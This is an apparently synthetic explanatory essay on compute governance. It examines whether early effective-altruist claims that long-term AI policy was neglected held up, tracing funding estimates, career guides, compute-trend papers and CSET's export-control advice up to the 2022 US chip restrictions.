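# Compute governance and the early claim that AI policy was neglected

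## What it means to call a research area neglected

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge of who has it, to pursue goals in AI policy. For example, a government might limit who may buy AI chips or require companies to report very large training runs. Around 2017, a few researchers and career advisers said that hardly anyone worked on long-term AI policy. Within about seven years, the United States had restricted exports of AI chips, and rules in the United States and the European Union used amounts of computation to decide which AI models to regulate. Whether that early claim was right depends partly on what they meant by "neglected", a word that people in this literature use in several senses.

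"Compute", short for computing power, means the processing that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the chips and data centres that supply it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe how governments can track compute to see who is building what, subsidise or restrict access to it, and use it to enforce rules, for example through limits built into the hardware.

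Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Researchers measure a training run (the long computation that produces a model) in total FLOP, and a chip in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. Heim and colleagues put the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 below 10^23 FLOP and models like GPT-4 about a hundred times higher.

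Two legal instruments use these quantities. An export control forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain places or buyers without a licence. A training-compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* defines AI policy, the wider field, as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He wrote "societal" because his sense of policy includes decisions by bodies other than governments. "AI governance" here means the same thing as AI policy.

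### A product of three ratios

The use of "neglected" to describe causes comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where an extra dollar or career does the most good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *ITN framework*. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, produced a quantitative version in late 2014. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published its own version in 2016, using the terms scale, solvability and neglectedness.

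Arepo (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, writes out the three ratios before criticising them. Multiplied together, they read:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once above a line and once below, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra person. The equation therefore holds by construction. It is useful because people may find the three ratios easier to estimate than the quantity on the left.

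As a hypothetical example, suppose that solving the whole problem would do 1,000 units of good, so that each percentage point is worth 10 units, and that a 1% rise in effort solves another 0.05% of the problem. In a field of 20 people, one newcomer raises effort by 5% and does 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 units of good. In a field of 500, the same newcomer raises effort by 0.2% and does 0.1 units of good, which is 25 times less.

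That factor of 25 assumes that a 1% rise in effort solves the same share of the problem in both fields. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) explain when this holds in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. Let W be the work done and X the progress made. If returns are logarithmic (X = a log W), an extra unit of work adds a/W, and each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress. If returns are linear (X = W), every worker adds as much as the last. Tractability, as the formula defines it, then rises exactly as fast as neglectedness falls, so the two offset each other and a low headcount would be no reason to join.

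Economists often use a curve on which the value of an extra unit falls as W raised to the power −η, where η = 1 gives logarithmic returns, η = 0 gives linear ones, and values in between give intermediate returns. ABlank (2024) notes in *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* that the funder Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but modelled GiveWell's returns with η = 0.375. At that value, an extra unit is worth a little over three times as much in a field of 20 as in a field of 500, rather than 25 times as much. A parameter for charitable giving shouldn't be applied directly to policy research, but the comparison shows how much of the 25-fold gap comes from the assumed curve.

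The case for steeply diminishing returns is that people take the easy opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Effective altruism as mining for gold*, compares an untouched area to ground with nuggets lying on the surface. Later arrivals need shovels, then heavy machinery. His example from AI safety is that the first book on superintelligence matters far more than the 101st.

Cotton-Barratt makes a more formal argument in *Areas of endeavour*. He imagines a research field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulty spans several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly linked to the value of solving them. There are then about as many problems needing 10 to 100 units of work as needing 100 to 1,000. Each band yields about the same total benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before, so total benefit grows logarithmically with work. This holds roughly under quite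 different assumptions about the order in which people tackle the problems. In one of his simulations, where researchers knew nothing about the problems and worked on all 100 at once, the marginal return fell to a quarter of its earlier level, while the logarithmic rule predicted a fifth.

Cotton-Barratt adds that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. Advisers most want to use the rule for fields near their beginning, such as one with 20 people, where it is least reliable.

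80,000 Hours may put less weight on the numbers than its readers do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores neglectedness on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with ten full-time staff scores 10, one with 100 scores 8, and one with 1,000 scores 6, so a field of 20 gets about 9.4 and a field of 500 about 6.6. If the two fields were alike in everything else, their total scores would differ by 2.8 points, and 80,000 Hours treats a difference of 3 or less as closer to a toss-up than a finding.

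### A count, a marginal value and a forecast

Cotton-Barratt prefers the word "uncrowdedness" because some people use "neglected" to mean that an area ought to get more resources, and others use it to mean that few people are looking at it. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines the term as how much good an additional person would do, but warns that most people hear "no one else is working on it". In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) doubts that people usually apply the idealised definitions under which the three factors multiply to expected value. Oesterheld expects that they instead use whatever is easiest to measure, such as a headcount, which matters only as a proxy for what more resources would achieve.

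Someone who calls AI policy neglected may therefore be making any of these claims:

- **A count.** Few people work on it now.
- **A marginal value.** One more person would add a lot.
- **A forecast.** Nobody else will arrive before the decisions are taken.

A careful survey of organisations can settle how many were working in an area at a given date, and later growth does not refute that count. The value of additional work also depends on how returns change as effort increases and on whether effort can make progress on the problem at all, so a survey alone cannot establish it. Only the claim about how many will enter the area later is a forecast that subsequent events can show to be wrong.

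A forecast that others are unlikely to enter an area is itself a reason to join it. Feng (2026), in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates this reason from diminishing returns, arguing that if others are unlikely to come, they are unlikely to duplicate what a newcomer does. 80,000 Hours tells readers to ask whether someone else would step in, and to consider where resources are heading as well as their current level. But it concedes that it has no general way to handle problems that will attract much more effort later, which is a serious gap for an area that governments were about to enter.

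### The same field with different deadlines

A field of 20 full-time people that grows 30% a year supplies 20 person-years of work in the first year, 26 in the second, about 34 in the third, and about 180 over five years. Suppose all of this work informs one government decision, returns are logarithmic in total person-years, and a newcomer joins at the start and stays until the decision. The newcomer's contribution is then roughly proportional to their person-years divided by everyone else's. Now suppose 100 government staff start work on the same question at the beginning of year 3.

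| Decision at the end of | Field's person-years | Newcomer's work relative to the field's | Total with 100 officials | Newcomer's work relative to that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 80 | 3.8% | 180 | 1.7% |
| Year 5 | 181 | 2.8% | 481 | 1.0% |
| Year 12 | 1,487 | 0.8% | 2,487 | 0.5% |

Although the count is 20 in every row, the value of joining varies almost eightfold between the best and worst cases, depending on when the decision is made and who else turns up. The advantage of an early decision is even larger per year of work. Without the officials, a person-year counts for nearly 19 times as much towards a decision in year 3 as towards one in year 12.

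Timing also changes which kind of work is worth doing. Cotton-Barratt notes that latecomers cannot help with early challenges; someone who joins in year 4, for example, can add nothing to a decision made in year 3. He also observes that early entrants have unusual influence over how many others follow. Suppose the newcomer recruits instead of doing research, and raises the field's growth from 30% to 31% a year. By year 3, recruiting has added less than one person-year of work, compared with the three the newcomer could have spent on research, but by year 12 it has added about 97 person-years, compared with twelve.

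The officials are the hardest part to model. The table counts an official's year as equal to a researcher's, which may greatly overstate their contribution if they have other aims or little time for the long-term question. If ten officials' years count as one researcher's year, the newcomer's figure for a decision in year 5 is 2.4%, only slightly below the 2.8% without officials. Officials might even make earlier research more valuable, since a worked-out proposal is more useful once someone has the authority and staff to adopt it. The arrival of government could therefore prove the forecast wrong and still leave the early joiners better placed than they expected.

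### Objections to the framework

A research area may have few people in it because sensible people looked at it and left. Hardly anyone works on perpetual motion machines, as Cotton-Barratt remarks, and this is no reason to start. Defenders reply that tractability is a separate ratio, on which a hopeless problem scores close to zero. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons. One such reason, it says, is that society gives too little weight to the interests of future generations, so work on their behalf goes undone even when it is feasible. The reply is sound, but it depends on an estimate of tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability and considers the hardest factor to score because it requires anticipating the future. An adviser who cannot tell whether a new field is tractable will be tempted to rely on the low headcount instead.

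Headcounts also depend on how the field is defined. Brundage separates short-term AI policy, such as liability for driverless cars, from long-term policy on much more advanced systems, but says the distinction "is not very solid". An expert on semiconductor trade might belong to both groups or neither. 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

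The remedy is to use the same boundary for all three ratios. If the imaginary field of 500 people is split into 25 equal parts of 20, one newcomer raises a part's effort by 5%. But each part accounts for only a twenty-fifth of the benefit, so each percentage point is worth 0.4 units instead of 10, and 0.4 × 0.05 × 5 gives 0.1, the same as before. The error comes from counting only the people in a narrow field, such as specialists in long-term AI policy, while crediting them with the whole benefit of AI going well.

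Work done for other reasons raises a similar difficulty. Few researchers work specifically on preventing ageing, yet 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on it probably comes from general biomedical research. When it assesses neglectedness, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort. It then lowers its estimate of solvability to account for the indirect work, because extra direct work will achieve less where others have already tried the promising approaches. In principle, the product of scale, neglectedness and solvability is still right. But a count of self-described specialists overstates the case for joining them if it is quoted without this correction.

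The objection that applies most strongly to policy work is that results can be all or nothing. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that effective altruists' methods assume benefits vary continuously with the scale of an effort, and that in many contexts this is false. Feng gives legislation as a case where early resources may achieve almost nothing until there are enough of them, so that returns rise before they fall. In such cases, the 21st person in a field could add more than the 5th. The usual answer is to work with probabilities. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, and one more competent researcher may slightly raise the chance of a good law even if the law itself either passes or fails. This works where the odds respond smoothly to effort, but a lone newcomer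 may hardly change them where a proposal needs a minimum team of engineers, lawyers and officials before anyone will take it seriously.

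## 2014 to 2019: the claims that AI policy was neglected

The early claims were based on funding. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (April 2016) called work on the risks of superintelligent machines "mostly neglected", with total funding well under $10 million a year. It didn't separate policy from technical research. Ten months later, Sebastian Farquhar of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published a more careful estimate in a guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

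Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) from machine superintelligence. If only part of an organisation's work was on the subject, he estimated the relevant share. For companies, he asked researchers roughly how much of their time they spent on safety, and estimated the cost of a full-time researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He tried to count money when it was spent, not when a funder announced it. For example, he assumed that recipients of grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that awarded its first round in 2015, spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

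| Year | AI safety spending | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | |
| 2015 | $3.28m | +87% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | +100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | +60% |

In 2014 almost all of this work took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical non-profit in Berkeley. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme. Farquhar called his 2017 figures "a very loose guess".

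Farquhar estimated that budgets for "AI strategy", the category most relevant to policy, grew by about 20% in 2016, while total spending doubled. Strategy here means the study of large questions about how governments, companies and others should handle very advanced AI. On those figures, its share of spending fell by two fifths that year (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6). FHI, together with a strategy centre it ran, was the only large group. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was much smaller, and a team at Yale on the global politics of AI worked mostly for little or no pay. Farquhar suspected that the path into non-technical work was harder to specify than the technical one, and suggested a PhD or master's course to fix that.

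Part of the spending gap between strategy and technical work reflects differences in what researchers cost. Several researchers moved from non-profits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI around this time, and Farquhar notes that such a move could raise a person's recorded cost about tenfold with a much smaller effect on output. The Yale team barely shows up in a budget count. Both distortions make strategy look smaller relative to technical research than it was in hours worked. They don't affect the finding that there was only one sizeable strategy centre, which is probably more informative than the spending gap.

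Robert Wiblin, director of research at 80,000 Hours, wrote in the organisation's problem profile of the time that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, and that spending would come to $9 million in 2017. Together the two figures work out to more than $90,000 per person, which is believable for a mixture of academics and company staff. Wiblin scored the problem 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, citing annual funding of $10 million. The headcount included technical researchers, and there was no separate count for policy.

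### Less than 10% of an unknown total

Brundage, also at FHI, made the case for policy specifically in his 2017 career guide for 80,000 Hours. He wrote that technical safety research had grown dramatically and that policy and strategy had "become relatively more neglected". He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt specifically with the highly capable systems that might be developed later. The larger and faster-growing part concerned nearer-term issues such as driverless cars and drones.

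He didn't say how he arrived at the 10% or how many people were in the field, so the figure can't be turned into a number of people. A group's share can also fall while the group grows. If long-term researchers increased from 20 to 30 while near-term ones increased from 200 to 400, the long-term share would drop from 9% to 7%.

The guide's nearest thing to a census is a "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing serious long-term work. It has eight entries:

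- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)
- two Cambridge centres, listed together, on existential risk and the future of intelligence
- DeepMind
- Google Brain
- OpenAI
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute
- the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank
- Harvard's Belfer Center

The count of eight may not date from 2017, because 80,000 Hours has edited the guide since. The guide lists GovAI, which took that name only in 2018, and its reading list now includes an overview of the field from 2022. FHI, where Brundage worked, is missing, presumably because GovAI, which began there, replaced it. But Wiblin's list of long-term policy centres from the time is about as short: FHI, the Yale group, DeepMind, OpenAI, the Alan Turing Institute and the two Cambridge centres.

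Wiblin counted the Turing Institute as long-term and CNAS as short-term, while Brundage's guide lists the Turing Institute under short-term work and CNAS under both headings. Because two documents from the same small organisation classify the same institutions differently, a figure like "less than 10%" is best read as "a small minority".

Brundage also defined the field more broadly when advising someone on where to apply. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) suggested to him that very few places were hiring. Brundage replied that it wasn't just FHI, and mentioned the Cambridge centres, the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, academic posts and policy jobs at technology companies. He advised applying widely and working in an adjacent area if necessary.

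These sources are less independent than they look. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017) presents Brundage's guide as an attempt to expand the supply of strategy workers, right after mentioning Farquhar's finding of slow growth. Brundage thanked Farquhar for feedback. Niel Bowerman, who helped both of them, was FHI's assistant director, and 80,000 Hours later hired him as its specialist on AI policy careers. The agreement between these sources is therefore mostly agreement among colleagues. Those colleagues were reasonably well placed to count their own group but poorly placed to notice people who never came to its workshops, and all of them were trying to recruit.

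Daniel Dewey, who ran grantmaking on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a funder of FHI, did check the claim against a year of events. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said that neglectedness "still looks really high". He had thought it quite possible that rising interest in artificial general intelligence would bring in other funders, but few had come. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy didn't know how to build a field of AI strategy. Machine learning departments already had people with the skills for technical safety research, but he could find no academic discipline whose members combined geopolitics, technology policy and a working knowledge of AI. His grants in the area were "scattered and experimental".

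If Dewey was right, more money alone would not have produced many more strategists in 2017, which complicates the argument from low numbers. A career guide helps a great deal when a field is short of people because nobody has thought of joining it. But if the shortage exists because the field has no teachers, no standard questions and few jobs, a guide mainly increases the number of applicants.

### Room for hundreds

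Two years later 80,000 Hours published a longer article about careers in the US government, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (Bowerman, 2019). Bowerman argued that the government was likely to be a key actor in how society develops and uses advanced AI. According to the original summary, there was "room for hundreds of people" to build expertise for such roles. The article drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and various former advisers and AI researchers.

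The surviving version of the article is 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), which the organisation revised in July 2023. The revised text shows where a number like "hundreds" comes from. 80,000 Hours thought at least 20 senior offices would deal with advanced AI and wanted a knowledgeable person in each. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, filling 20 posts takes 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 entrants. The organisation guesses that a typical reader who takes a federal job in Washington has a better than 6% chance of joining the Senior Executive Service, the layer of officials just below political appointees. At 6%, it would take about 330 entrants. 80,000 Hours also wanted an academic field of dozens or perhaps hundreds of people.

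These are estimates of how many people the work could use, and the article gives no count of how many were already doing it. The evidence of a shortage is anecdotal. Speakers at every national security and technology conference that 80,000 Hours attended lamented the government's lack of AI expertise. That is decent evidence that agencies wanted to hire, but 80,000 Hours concedes that much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers and other technical specialists. It also acknowledges diminishing returns, but judges that the field was far from the point where they would matter.

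So none of these documents from 2016 to 2019 contains a headcount of AI policy workers. The closest figures, which cover AI safety as a whole, are fewer than 100 people in 2017 and around 300 in 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*.

### What they expected governments to do

Brundage wrote that governments are "typically not on the cutting edge" of new policy ideas, at least for long-term AI policy. He added that this might change as people came to appreciate AI's importance for security and the economy. He also thought it would "likely be years" before implementing long-term policy became as critical as researching it.

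He therefore ranked careers in research above careers in advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate. He told Wiblin that people in the field knew roughly what they wanted to avoid, above all an arms race, but had nothing yet that was "super actionable". He compared the field to technical AI safety a few years earlier, when researchers had described the problem but had no concrete research agenda. He also worried that a campaigner who persuaded governments that AI confers a strategic advantage might start the race that researchers hoped to prevent.

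This made Brundage cautious about governments taking the lead. He wanted them to hire experts who could handle a crisis and think about effects on jobs, which he considered easy wins. For longer-term issues, he wanted a collaborative proposal ready first, so that the US government would not get involved purely to accelerate American AI. In mid-2017, it showed little sign of getting involved. Brundage saw a lot of discussion but "not a lot of institution building", and the White House had not yet nominated a director for its Office of Science and Technology Policy.

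Others expected or feared greater government involvement. Wiblin wrote that if AI turned out to bring the most important changes of the century, governments were "sure to take a keen interest". Dewey foresaw arms races or even pre-emptive conflict once powerful actors noticed what was coming. The common position was therefore that governments would get involved at some point, perhaps soon, but would lack good ideas about the long term unless somebody had prepared them.

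By 2019 the emphasis had moved towards getting people into government, though with reservations. The revised 80,000 Hours article still recommends a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, because the companies are likely to matter more in the near term. It warns that the median entrant will probably have little social impact. A person would have much impact only if they were in the right office when an important decision came up, and nobody could say which office that would be.

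According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020. The US Congress of 2019 and 2020 was the most AI-focused in history. A prediction in 2017 that AI policy in general would stay neglected would have been wrong within about two years.

None of these writers quite predicted that, and national strategies are weak evidence about long-term work. In *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, New (2018) argued for a strategy to keep America's lead over countries such as China, France and the United Kingdom. New wanted the federal government to support the development and adoption of AI, which is close to the kind of involvement that had worried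 Brundage. An official who spent 2019 on such a strategy was working on AI policy by any ordinary definition, but may have contributed nothing to the questions on Brundage's list.

### Computing power in passing

None of these documents names compute governance as a subject. Computing power comes up in one of the many research questions in the Brundage guide, on cybersecurity. The question is whether anyone should subsidise or regulate the defenders' computing resources if hackers and the institutions they attack are in a "computing power arms race". Later writers would discuss subsidising and regulating AI developers, but this question concerns banks, hospitals and others that hold sensitive data.

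In the interview, Brundage worried that competing developers would be tempted to add more hardware or data to a system before they understood how it would behave. Appeals to restraint would fail if restraint meant losing, so he wanted arrangements that developers would have their own reasons to join. As an example, he told Wiblin that developers could agree among themselves that anyone who wanted "the latest breakthroughs or the latest computing power" must accept safety monitoring and follow certain best practices. A company that refused would fall behind, so the desire to stay at the front would give it a reason to comply, when normally it would be a reason to cut corners.

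For this to work, the group must control computing power that outsiders can't get elsewhere, and the benefit of access must outweigh the burden of monitoring for developers. Brundage didn't discuss either condition or who would do the monitoring, and he said twice that the example was not worked out. But another of his answers in the interview is relevant to the first condition. Asked whether countries could agree to slow AI down, as they had with some weapons, he said it was fortunate that computing power and talent were concentrated in a fairly small number of organisations, and that there was "pretty much no chance" of an unknown outsider overtaking them. He suggested that a handful of companies and countries might therefore manage to be cautious together late in development and allow time to vet one another's safety procedures.

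These two remarks contain much of the later case for compute governance: computing power is scarce, few hold it, and access to it can be made conditional. But Brundage imagined developers trading access for safety, whereas the first large government measure, the US export controls, denied chips to a rival country. He was hardly forecasting that in the interview. He was giving an example of the kind of proposal he wanted somebody to develop, and FHI reported the next month that he had begun a paper on verifiable and enforceable agreements in AI safety.

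### Who was left out

Farquhar said he had left out near-term AI policy, as well as mainstream computer science on verification, auditing and transparency, whose relevance was hard to judge. He noted that the MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million centre, whose plans were still unclear. That sum was more than two and a half times his forecast for the entire field in 2017. If the centre spent it evenly over five years, it would spend $5.4 million a year, so counting this one institution could raise the 2017 total by half.

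Brundage counted near-term work differently. He knew about AI ethics, driverless-car liability and drone rules, which make up most of his other 90%. He also took some account of defence think tanks, since he named CNAS, the Belfer Center and the RAND Corporation as places to work. There were plenty of experts in security studies, but he remarked that they were underrepresented in AI policy.

The blind spot was in trade and semiconductors. Brundage suggested more than a dozen parts of the US government as possible employers, from military research agencies to the Department of Labor and, for drones, the Federal Aviation Administration. He did not include the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. His survey of useful disciplines ranges from philosophy to intelligence studies but omits chip manufacturing and trade law. The current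 80,000 Hours article lists both BIS and the office that administers US chip subsidies. Congress funded those subsidies only in 2022, so at least the subsidy office was added after the original 2019 article.

It was still reasonable in 2017 to leave export-control lawyers out of the count, since they spent no time on superintelligence and probably little on AI. The estimate of the community looks about right within its chosen boundary: one sizeable strategy centre, a handful of smaller groups, and fewer than 100 people, even including technical researchers. The charge that these writers were wrong about the world is only half fair to Brundage, who said plainly that most AI policy work was happening elsewhere and growing faster.

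The omission is a bigger problem for any forecast based on the count. BIS already had staff who decided which technologies could leave the country. They could start working on AI chips without anyone joining the field Brundage described, and without reading its work. How soon a government might act on computing power depended on people like these, on the chip analysts who could tell them what to restrict, and on whether the White House wanted it done. Farquhar's budgets and Wiblin's headcount include no information about these factors.

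Near-term AI ethics was closer to compute governance than the division between near-term and long-term work suggested. In April 2018 the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018) had Brundage and Tim Hwang as guests on its podcast. Hwang directed an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI at Harvard and MIT, the sort of institution that a count of long-term specialists would leave out. That same year he published a paper on computational power and its consequences for AI policy.

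## 2018 to 2022: computing power becomes a subject of policy research

Writers on AI and society in the 2010s usually noted that faster chips had made recent breakthroughs possible, then focused on the software. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that this left out who makes the chips and where. Much of the paper covers semiconductors and trade, which Brundage's career guide overlooked.

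Hwang found that a few companies dominated the chip industry. In late 2017 Nvidia had 72.8% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics that turned out to suit neural networks. Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, which had 59% of the world's contract chipmaking in 2016. Few firms could afford to enter that business, since one advanced plant could cost up to $20 billion.

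Hwang concluded that hardware is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to hide. He expected export controls to play a significant role, and noted that the US Commerce Department already reviewed sales of high-performance computers to certain countries. He probably would not have counted towards the 2017 estimates, but within about a year of them he had set out much of the case for compute governance.

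### A number for the trend

Two months after Hwang's paper, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold over that period, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI estimated the computation used in each training run in one of two ways, and it applied both to AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The first method counts arithmetic operations. AlexNet's developers passed 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as running the network, so the total is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The second method uses chip time. Two GPUs, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second, ran for five and a half days at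 an assumed third of full speed, which also gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. An outsider can therefore estimate the size of a training run from a few published facts, but cannot estimate the quality of a laboratory's ideas that way.

OpenAI drew few policy conclusions. It urged early work on safety and malicious use, and later suggested more public funding for academic AI research. Others, including Carey (2018) in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long such growth could last. That pace did not last long. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the top of the trend, used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have passed 10^26 FLOP in mid-2020. GPT-4, released in 2023, used only about a fifth of that.

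### Hardware as evidence

In 2017 Brundage wanted safety agreements that competing developers could check. By 2020 he was at OpenAI, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for developers to prove their claims about their systems. Three of the proposals concerned hardware.

One proposal was to build security features into AI chips. Some ordinary processors have a secure enclave, a sealed-off area that protects data and programs even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. With remote attestation, a chip can also use a secret key to sign a statement about what it is running, which someone elsewhere can check. Together, such features might guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. Researchers had already trained a small model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took about 5% longer,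 and the model was slightly less accurate. But specialised AI chips had no enclaves, and adding one to every new design would be expensive. Features like these, which report, verify or limit how chips are used, later became known as hardware-enabled mechanisms.

Another proposal was to measure compute precisely. If an auditor learns that a company has 10,000 chips and that its declared projects account for 2,000 of them, the auditor can ask about the other 8,000. This kind of audit needs a common standard for measuring compute, which did not exist. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes much less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, yet a simple FLOP count includes both equally. The recommendation was only that one or more laboratories account for the compute used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same.

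The remaining proposal was for governments to fund computing power for academics, so that people outside the companies could test the companies' claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also identifies cloud providers, which rent out computing power, as a promising place to intervene, because each one serves many customers.

### GovAI, CSET and the case for controlling equipment

Two research centres took up the subject. Allan Dafoe, who had led the small Yale group on the global politics of AI, built up GovAI inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2018. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in January 2019, under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year. That was slightly more than Farquhar's forecast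 for all AI safety spending in 2017, though CSET studied much besides compute. Policy research had already grown beyond the handful of small groups working on it in 2017, although CSET's grant was not evidence that outsiders were arriving, because Open Philanthropy was already funding the field.

CSET worked on export controls from the start. In November 2018, the Commerce Department had asked for comments on controlling emerging technologies, and Matheny (2019) replied by letter on 10 January. Flynn (2020) developed the same advice a year later in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*.

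| Possible target | CSET's advice in 2019 and 2020 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms, most datasets | No new controls | Much is already public, and controls would hurt US companies and drive researchers away |
| Software for specific uses such as surveillance, militarily sensitive data | Narrow controls, mostly through existing rules | Owners already want to limit copying, and many AI researchers would approve |
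| Chipmaking equipment | Strict controls, as a high priority | A few firms in allied democracies make it, and it is hard to copy or steal |
| AI chips in general | No broad controls yet | Buyers would switch to Chinese chips |
| AI chips for particular uses and users | Carefully targeted controls where appropriate | The United States keeps its sales and its leverage |

The argument depends on the order in which the United States imposes export controls. If it blocks chips but still sells the machines that make them, Chinese buyers turn to Chinese chipmakers, who gain money and experience and can buy the machines they need to expand. If it blocks the machines first, Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap, and later limits on chips have more effect. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of these machines.

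Matheny and Flynn both support this with the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, the builders used a Chinese design, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. The example is weaker than it looks, because the ban may have led the builders to use a Chinese chip but can hardly have prompted its design. Both authors date the ban to 2016, but Matheny's references include a news report about it from April 2015, and TaihuLight was the fastest by June 2016. Fourteen months is very little time to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, so Chinese engineers had presumably started well before the ban. Flynn's remark that the processors may have been made with imported equipment is better evidence for controlling equipment.

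In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced chip factories without this equipment. Saif Khan then covered the rules already in force in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), and published two more papers in January 2021. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* assessed where the United States and its allies had the most leverage, and CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended policies to keep China reliant on imports of advanced chips.

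*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a list compiled at GovAI, summarises Khan's advice as preserving a bottleneck and then using it. Khan recommended controls on equipment, materials, and certain design software and intellectual property to preserve the bottleneck. The next step was to consider controls on advanced chips for the Chinese state, its supercomputing organisations, companies working with the military, and violators of human rights. Khan did not recommend cutting off ordinary Chinese companies.

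Like CSET, the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, had recommended controls to protect the lead in chipmaking equipment, as the law firm MassPoint noted in January 2020. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank on technology policy, opposed controls imposed by the United States alone and wanted joint controls with other chipmaking countries. The Commerce Department was already asking the question, so it's hard to say how much CSET's answer changed. Its clearest contribution was probably to specify which machines to control, from which countries, and in what order.

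Anderljung and Carlier wanted the bottleneck used sparingly, because they thought most of its value lay in keeping countries dependent on one another and letting the United States and its allies track advanced chips. Anderljung guessed that US policymakers would find it very difficult to hold back, and that overuse would push China to invest heavily in its own industry. Sixteen months later, in October 2022, the United States restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment together.

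### Why compute looked easier to govern

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Between 2018 and 2023, writers at GovAI and elsewhere developed the case for governing compute by comparing it with the other three.

Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer new to AI policy, observed in his series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that the largest computing centres are the size of football fields and need huge amounts of power and cooling water. Because compute is physical, an inspector can find such a building more easily than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. But finding the building doesn't reveal what the computers inside are doing, and a few hundred chips in a warehouse are much easier to hide.

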